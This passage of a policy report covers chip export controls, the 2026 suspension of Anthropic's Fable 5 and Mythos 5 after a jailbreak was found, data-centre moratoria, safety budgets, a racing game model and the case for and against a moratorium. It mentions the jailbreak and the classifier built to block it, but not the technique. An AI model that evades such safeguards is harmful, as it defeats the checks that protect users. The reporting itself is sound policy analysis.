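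Critics of the controls point to three ways around them:

- **Smuggling.** The estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 is large compared with legal alternatives. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.
- **Chinese chips.** Huawei's output should grow, but its chips have been harder to train on. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on them.
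- **Efficiency.** DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the computation that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 did as well or better on many tests.

Efficiency gains are the most serious problem for the export controls, because they let developers do more with the chips they already have. But DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips that the first set of rules did not block, so the model does not show that Chinese companies can do without American hardware. American companies can also apply DeepSeek's published methods with many more chips. The controls therefore seem to have made Chinese frontier training slower and more expensive without preventing it, though nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

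Congress may tighten chip export controls further. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over the remote use of controlled items. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Like other pending bills, all three lapse in January unless Congress passes them first, alone or as part of the defence bill. Industry opposition has weakened because Jensen Huang, whom The Straits Times called the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as head of Nvidia in November.

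### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to models made by an American company, Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and their report reached the government. An administration official told Axios that officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it (*Scoop*, 2026).

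On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it complied by cutting off everyone worldwide, including Americans.

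#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the department can privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security noted. For this one he cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

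1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both are a poor fit. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Both also depend on the idea that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

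The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of this kind.

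The November chip rule stretches the law in a similar way. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. A court ruling that remote use is not an export could therefore weaken both the chip rule and the June letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

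Four House members, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether other public models could do the same things, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). Kessler later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

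#### Why it ended

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to his letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them for both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

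Officials gave different accounts of what had to happen before the controls could be lifted. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Sacks, quoted by InfoQ (2026), wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that Fable would return "as soon as possible". When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

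In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. But Anthropic maintained that the original danger was slight. It said that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same security holes, and that every model it tested could write the one working exploit in the report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Commerce Department has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders check.

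If Anthropic is right, the episode shows the risk of vague standards. No company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a government that recalled every model with a minor jailbreak would in effect impose a moratorium on nearly all frontier releases, which nobody in the administration wanted.

#### What the order did not stop

The order did not mention training or stop Anthropic from training models, and the company trained its new classifier while the order was in force. All its other models stayed available, and it launched another, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the time Fable 5 returned, as Anthropic's *Newsroom* shows. American employees could legally keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company.

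The order did restrict some internal use by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for the full 18 days. Frontier laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, so this may have slowed some work on later models, though neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of the delay. The restriction was also odd as a safety measure, since a model that helps build its successor is no less dangerous when an American supervises it.

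The order's effect on other companies may outlast the suspension, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight is less likely to refuse the government's voluntary pre-release review. OpenAI began its restricted release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they avoid the review.

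Yet by November the administration had removed one of the clearer legal tools for controlling a model. The chip rule formally deleted a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, though Holland & Knight noted that BIS had never enforced it. To restrict another model, officials would probably have to rely on the same contested powers they used in June, unless Congress gives them better ones.

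### Power, water and data centres

Governments that limit data centres usually do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Texas has paused grid approvals for large new users of electricity, and it is the most important case because so many companies want to build there. By late 2025, large users had asked ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, for more than 200 gigawatts, about 70% of it for data centres. The record peak demand on ERCOT's grid was 85.5 gigawatts. Many of the requests were speculative, but ERCOT still had to work out which ones it could serve.

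Texas had already begun to tighten its rules with SB 6, a 2025 state law that requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to pay for grid studies, disclose whether they have made duplicate requests, and accept power cuts in an emergency. For comparison, a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations on H100s needs about 40 megawatts. A pause on approving new grid connections doesn't affect a data centre that is already connected. A company that generates all its own power off the grid doesn't need a connection, and several developers have turned to on-site gas turbines for this reason.

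Electricity prices are another motive. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, the independent market monitor estimated that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. Customers pay much of that through their bills. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to pause data centres of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She accepted the case for a pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a closed paper mill.

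St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban on new data centres in August 2025 after residents objected to one near the wells that supply the city's water. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. That figure includes projects stopped or delayed by lawsuits and zoning disputes as well as by moratoria. A developer whose project fails in one county often builds it in another.

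Other countries show what happens when a pause lasts for years:

| Place | Measure | Reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to early 2022 | Electricity, land and carbon emissions | Much of the growth moved across the border to Johor, in Malaysia |
| Dublin area | Almost no new grid connections since 2021 | Risk of power shortages | Data centres' electricity use in Ireland rose by 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 |
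| Netherlands | Nine-month stop on permits for the largest sites in 2022 | Land and renewable power | The government exempted two areas and later made the limits permanent elsewhere |

Irish data centres used more electricity during the pause because companies filled sites that already had connections. Ireland replaced its approach in December 2025 with a policy that lets new data centres connect if they provide enough generation or storage of their own.

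Singapore's pause saved electricity at home, but some of the computing it turned away went to Johor, in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021, and by 2024 companies had built or planned more than a gigawatt. Some of that capacity went to Chinese companies, which could rent chips there that Washington would not let them import. BIS is now trying to stop these rentals. Malaysia is also tightening its own rules. Johor has stopped approving the types of data centre that use the most water, and in November 2026 the country's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

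### Slowing a rival, slowing everyone, or moving the work

American export controls on chips slow Chinese AI developers, but they probably do much less to slow AI as a whole, because chipmakers have struggled to keep up with demand. When Nvidia cannot sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can usually sell it to an American one. The Chinese company then trains less and the American company more, so the world's most capable model may arrive just as soon, or sooner. The controls could still help with a later slowdown, as Amodei hopes, by giving American developers enough of a lead to slow down without falling behind, but only if they choose to do so.

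The June order came closer to slowing everyone, because customers in every country lost access to the same two models. But it restricted only one company's products, and only for 18 days, and users could switch to a competitor the same evening. To slow the frontier, officials would have had to apply the same standard to OpenAI and Google, and to cover training and internal use.

Most limits on data centres only move the work elsewhere. A developer that can't connect a data centre in Dublin or St. Charles can build in another place, which normally delays the project by some months and adds some cost but doesn't end it. Relocating becomes harder as more places refuse. Texas matters more than Missouri because developers have gone there when other grids were full. A long pause there, together with refusals in several other states, could delay every American developer that needs a new site. The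 delay would be shortest for companies that already have large data centres, because they could keep training while newcomers waited for power.

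## Why do governments that warn of the danger keep racing?

Andy Burnham warns that AI may soon be beyond human control, and Ursula von der Leyen wants self-improving AI to slow down, yet Britain and the EU are both paying for more computing power. It is useful to check speeches like theirs against public budgets, which show what a government wants enough to fund.

### What the money goes to

The American body that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is small. Congress allowed it at most $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. On 30 November, the Associated Press (2026) still put its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

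The White House has asked for more in fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the center's requested budget as $27 million. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports a request for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in the same year. The White House also wants $4.2 billion for military "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a programme that had no money in the two previous years. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that all of this depends on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

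Britain set aside £2 billion for AI for the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). AISI's share was £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025). The rest includes funding for the promised twentyfold expansion of public computing and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

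| Country and period | Safety body | AI capability and infrastructure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal 2026 | $10m at most | $293m announced for AI in science | 29 to 1 |
| US, fiscal 2027, requested | $27m | $1.2bn for AI supercomputers | 44 to 1 |
| US, fiscal 2027, requested | $27m | $4.2bn for military AI infrastructure | 156 to 1 |
| UK, 2026–27 to 2029–30, planned in 2025 | £240m | £1.76bn for the rest of the AI plan | 7 to 1 |

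The British ratio is much lower than the American ones, but in 2025 Britain still planned to expand AI capability while only maintaining safety work. DSIT, the British science and technology department, planned to cut AISI's budget from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million a year (DSIT, 2025). In 2026–27 the department's digital economy unit got an extra £150.3 million, mainly for AI computing and the Sovereign AI Unit (DSIT, 2026). That increase was two and a half times AISI's planned budget for the year.

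The October 2026 Budget changed the balance somewhat. AISI is to get another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not say over how many years. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's budget to about £90 million a year. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts at least £415 million of new money for AI security, against £140 million for Sovereign AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also mentions £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

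These comparisons are only a rough guide to priorities. Testing a model costs far less than building a supercomputer, so a gap between the two budgets is unsurprising. Some of the computing also helps safety research, since the AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of it. Governments also pay for safety work elsewhere, including classified testing that these figures omit. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with outside partners, had £27 million by February 2026. A law that made developers wait would cost taxpayers very little, so a small safety budget does not prove that a government is unwilling to restrain developers.

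On the other hand, some of the American center's money is for competition. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the purposes of the increase. In ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress who wanted more money for the center's parent agency also appealed to America's "edge" in AI. Congress gave $235 million in 2026 to the bureau that enforces export controls, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS bill summary and highlights*. That is more than 20 times what the center got, although the bureau polices many goods other than AI chips.

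Private money pays for nearly all frontier training, so a government can do a lot to speed up the race just by approving data centres and leaving the companies alone.

### A small model of the race

American officials give two main reasons for moving fast. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that a main motive was the belief that AI can speed up science, according to *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026). Darío Gil, who runs the administration's AI science initiative, the Genesis Mission, stresses competition with China. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," he said in April, as quoted in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026).

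The United States and China each want to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", as Lizzi C. Lee put it in an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times carried. A small game shows how this sort of fear can keep two states racing even when both would prefer to slow down. The numbers are purely an illustration. Each state chooses to slow or race, and *h* stands for the shared harm that racing is expected to cause. If both race, each suffers all of *h*, and if only one does, each suffers half of it. State A's scores are:

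| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3 | −h/2 |
| A races | 4 − h/2 | 2 − h |

B's scores are the mirror image. If B slows, A does better by racing when 4 − h/2 > 3, which means *h* is below 2. If B races, A does better by racing too when 2 − h > −h/2, which means *h* is below 4. Three examples show the results:

| Shared harm | If B slows, A gets | If B races, A gets | A's best choice |
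|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 3 by slowing, 3.5 by racing | −0.5 by slowing, 1 by racing | Race |
| h = 3 | 3 by slowing, 2.5 by racing | −1.5 by slowing, −1 by racing | Do what B does |
| h = 5 | 3 by slowing, 1.5 by racing | −2.5 by slowing, −3 by racing | Slow |

When *h* is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up with less than the 3 it would have had if both had slowed. When *h* is between 2 and 4, the game is a stag hunt. Each state does better by matching the other, so both may slow or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do. When *h* is above 4, each state does better by slowing, whatever the other does.

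Verification matters most in the middle case. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will slow. A's average scores are then:

- by slowing: 3p − (1 − p)(h/2)
- by racing: p(4 − h/2) + (1 − p)(2 − h)

Slowing is better for A when *p* > 2 − *h*/2. If *h* is 3, A should slow when it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If *h* is 2.5, it needs to be more than 75% sure. Inspections could provide that confidence. If *h* were 1, A would race even if it knew that B was slowing, so a deal would need penalties or rewards large enough to change the scores, as well as inspections. If *h* were 5, A would slow whatever B did.

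Leaders who disagree about *h* expect different payoffs. If A's leader believes it is 1 and B's believes it is 3, A will race whatever B does. B knows this and races too, even though both leaders believe they would be better off if both slowed. Perfect inspections would only confirm to B that A was racing. Someone would first have to change A's leader's mind about *h*, or offer A enough to make slowing worthwhile.

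Trump has dismissed the danger often enough to suggest that he would put *h* below 2. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, which in effect puts *h* far above 4. Most governments have said too little about the size of the risk for anyone to estimate where they would put *h*.

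In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when betrayal would harm them less and when they can see what the other side is doing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to AI in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence, above all that it would bring enormous military power, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. They therefore see the problem as one of trust and conclude that cooperation is in each state's interest.

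*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The fastest team wins, but the less safety it has chosen, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to choose less safety. Two governments should therefore be careful about what information they exchange. Proof that both have slowed down should help, but news that one is close to overtaking the other might not.

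A game with two players and two choices leaves out a lot. Governments can choose from many speeds and change their minds every few months, and the American race is mostly between companies. The word "race" can also do harm. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to neglect safety, even if nobody is racing.

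### Testing the other explanations

Besides fearing a rival, governments may keep racing because some officials doubt the danger. Those officials can find experts who agree with them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that societies can adapt to it. Other experts are more worried. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

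Doubt explains Trump's policy fairly well, but not Burnham's or von der Leyen's, unless they don't believe their own speeches. They may have a milder doubt, accepting that a disaster is possible but thinking that it is years away or that other people will prevent it, while a slowdown would cost money before the next election. Governments also tend to count only harm to their own citizens. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so its government could earn much of the profit from a risky model while bearing a small part of the damage from a global cyberattack. This doesn't apply to human extinction, which a government would have good reason to prevent even if it considered only its own voters.

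Economic dependence has become a better explanation as investment has grown. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though they made up about 4% of the economy. He cautioned that other industries would probably have grown faster without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Even so, a president who stopped the boom would risk a recession. But governments also rejected a pause in March 2023, when they had far less AI investment to protect, so dependence probably strengthens their reluctance more than it causes it.

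Governments clearly want AI for their armed forces, but much of their spending goes to weapons that don't need a frontier model. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. For 2027 it requested $53.6 billion for a broader category that includes drones and logistics, DefenseScoop reported. An army could buy all these drones during a freeze on frontier training. The $4.2 billion request for AI infrastructure is better evidence of a military motive, and so is the fear that a rival's models will find security holes first.

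Being first may matter less than governments think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied three industrial revolutions and argued that countries rose by spreading new general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, more than by leading the industries that invented them. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could slow its frontier laboratories and still gain most of the strategic benefit by using existing models. The pattern might not hold if AI can improve itself, because a small lead could then grow very quickly.

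Lobbying has shaped AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and 15 described how companies influence which issues governments discuss. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to oppose strict AI rules. Its backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who called for limits on superintelligence fifteen months later.

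Lobbying seems to weaken particular laws more than it determines whether a country wants to lead in AI. If it were the main reason for the race, governments should have become more cautious when Anthropic and OpenAI began asking for limits, but the White House did not. It may have been listening to other companies, since Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and Nvidia sells chips to all sides. Lobbying also explains little about China, where the party has much more power over companies than they have over it.

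### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

Some people want to win the race because they take the danger seriously. They argue that a careful country can stop to make its systems safe only if it is ahead of its rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work, but a lead of a month or two would not. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development also depends on keeping China behind.

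On this view, a leader acting alone can safely slow down only by the length of its lead. If China is seven months behind and develops at a constant speed, the United States can pause for up to seven months before China catches up. The reasoning is sound if being overtaken is worse than the danger that the pause reduces, and if the rival would keep developing even if the leader paused.

Chinese developers may not keep up their pace if American developers stop, because they learn from American models. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT, according to the Los Angeles Times. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies used the technique. If the agencies are right, a pause in America would also deprive Chinese developers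 of newer models to copy, so they would take longer to catch up than their current lag suggests.

A lead in months is also a poor measure of a lead in ability. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, a seven-month lead puts the leader's model about 3.4 times higher on that measure (2^(7/4)). If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead puts it about 11 times higher (2^(7/2)). This could be a reason to save the lead for later, when more can be done in each month. But the models would also be hardest to understand then, and an American government might discover too late that it should have paused.

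Whoever is ahead may never want to use that lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds after learning this. AI laboratories and ministries that have worked for years to stay ahead may find it just as hard to stop.

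Several companies also share the American lead, so one that slowed down by seven months would probably fall behind its American rivals long before China overtook it. The United States can use its lead to slow down only if the government makes the companies do so together or lets them agree to it, and so far the Trump administration has done neither. Lengthening the lead with chip controls may also make Beijing less willing to discuss a joint slowdown.

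### The case against a moratorium

A government could believe all the warnings and still think that a moratorium would do more harm than good. Most obviously, a moratorium would delay the benefits of better models. The Genesis Mission funds nearly 300 projects in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy, and better models might speed up many of them. The White House plans to spend heavily on AI-assisted research while cutting other science funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

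Advocates of a moratorium reply that a freeze on frontier training would leave existing AI in use. For example, HM Treasury says that British hospitals use AI to help analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, and that the average wait for a follow-up scan has fallen from 6.3 days to 5.6. Hospitals could keep using these tools during a freeze, but it would delay whatever needs a more capable model, and nobody knows how much that is.

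A rough calculation shows what is at stake. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than:

30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Opponents can reply that a year's delay might not reduce the risk at all, and that AI might help prevent other catastrophes. People who also count future generations will accept a much longer delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction.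 He found that people who gain little from extra wealth should accept only small risks, but might reasonably accept much larger ones if AI also helped them live longer.

A moratorium might also make progress more sudden when it ended, because chips would pile up in the meantime. The computing power used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the available hardware kept growing fourfold each year during a two-year ban, the first training run afterward could be 16 times larger than the last one before it. Developers would skip the smaller steps that let people find problems early. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), and added that safety researchers need stronger models to study.

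Hardware would probably not keep growing at that rate, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. They would still want some to serve customers, so the problem would shrink but not disappear. A government could also lift the ban by gradually raising a cap on computing power. Belrose's point about research was stronger in 2023. Amodei thinks current models are advanced enough to study.

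Some people fear the authority that would enforce a ban more than they fear the models. A strict ban would need officials to monitor data centres around the world, and the governments enforcing it might exempt their own armies and spies. Secret military projects could continue while universities and small companies had to stop. Supporters answer that a race concentrates power too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a few people who controlled very advanced AI could seize a country without needing the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A moratorium would delay that danger, but it would have to forbid secret government training as firmly as commercial training, which is the part the most powerful states would find hardest to accept.

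Enforcement may be the most serious problem. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. A similar breach of an AI ban could leave the least trustworthy government with the most capable model. Smaller breaches would matter more as training became more efficient.

The ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer had a better result. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising, although countries should have stopped making it by 2010. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. CFC-11 was easier to police than AI would be, because anyone with the right instruments can measure it in the air and substitutes were available. Still, the case shows that a ban can survive some cheating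 if others discover it early. A moratorium on AI would survive a company with a few hundred smuggled chips, which might train a model years behind the frontier, but a government with a hidden data centre the size of OpenAI's could ruin it.
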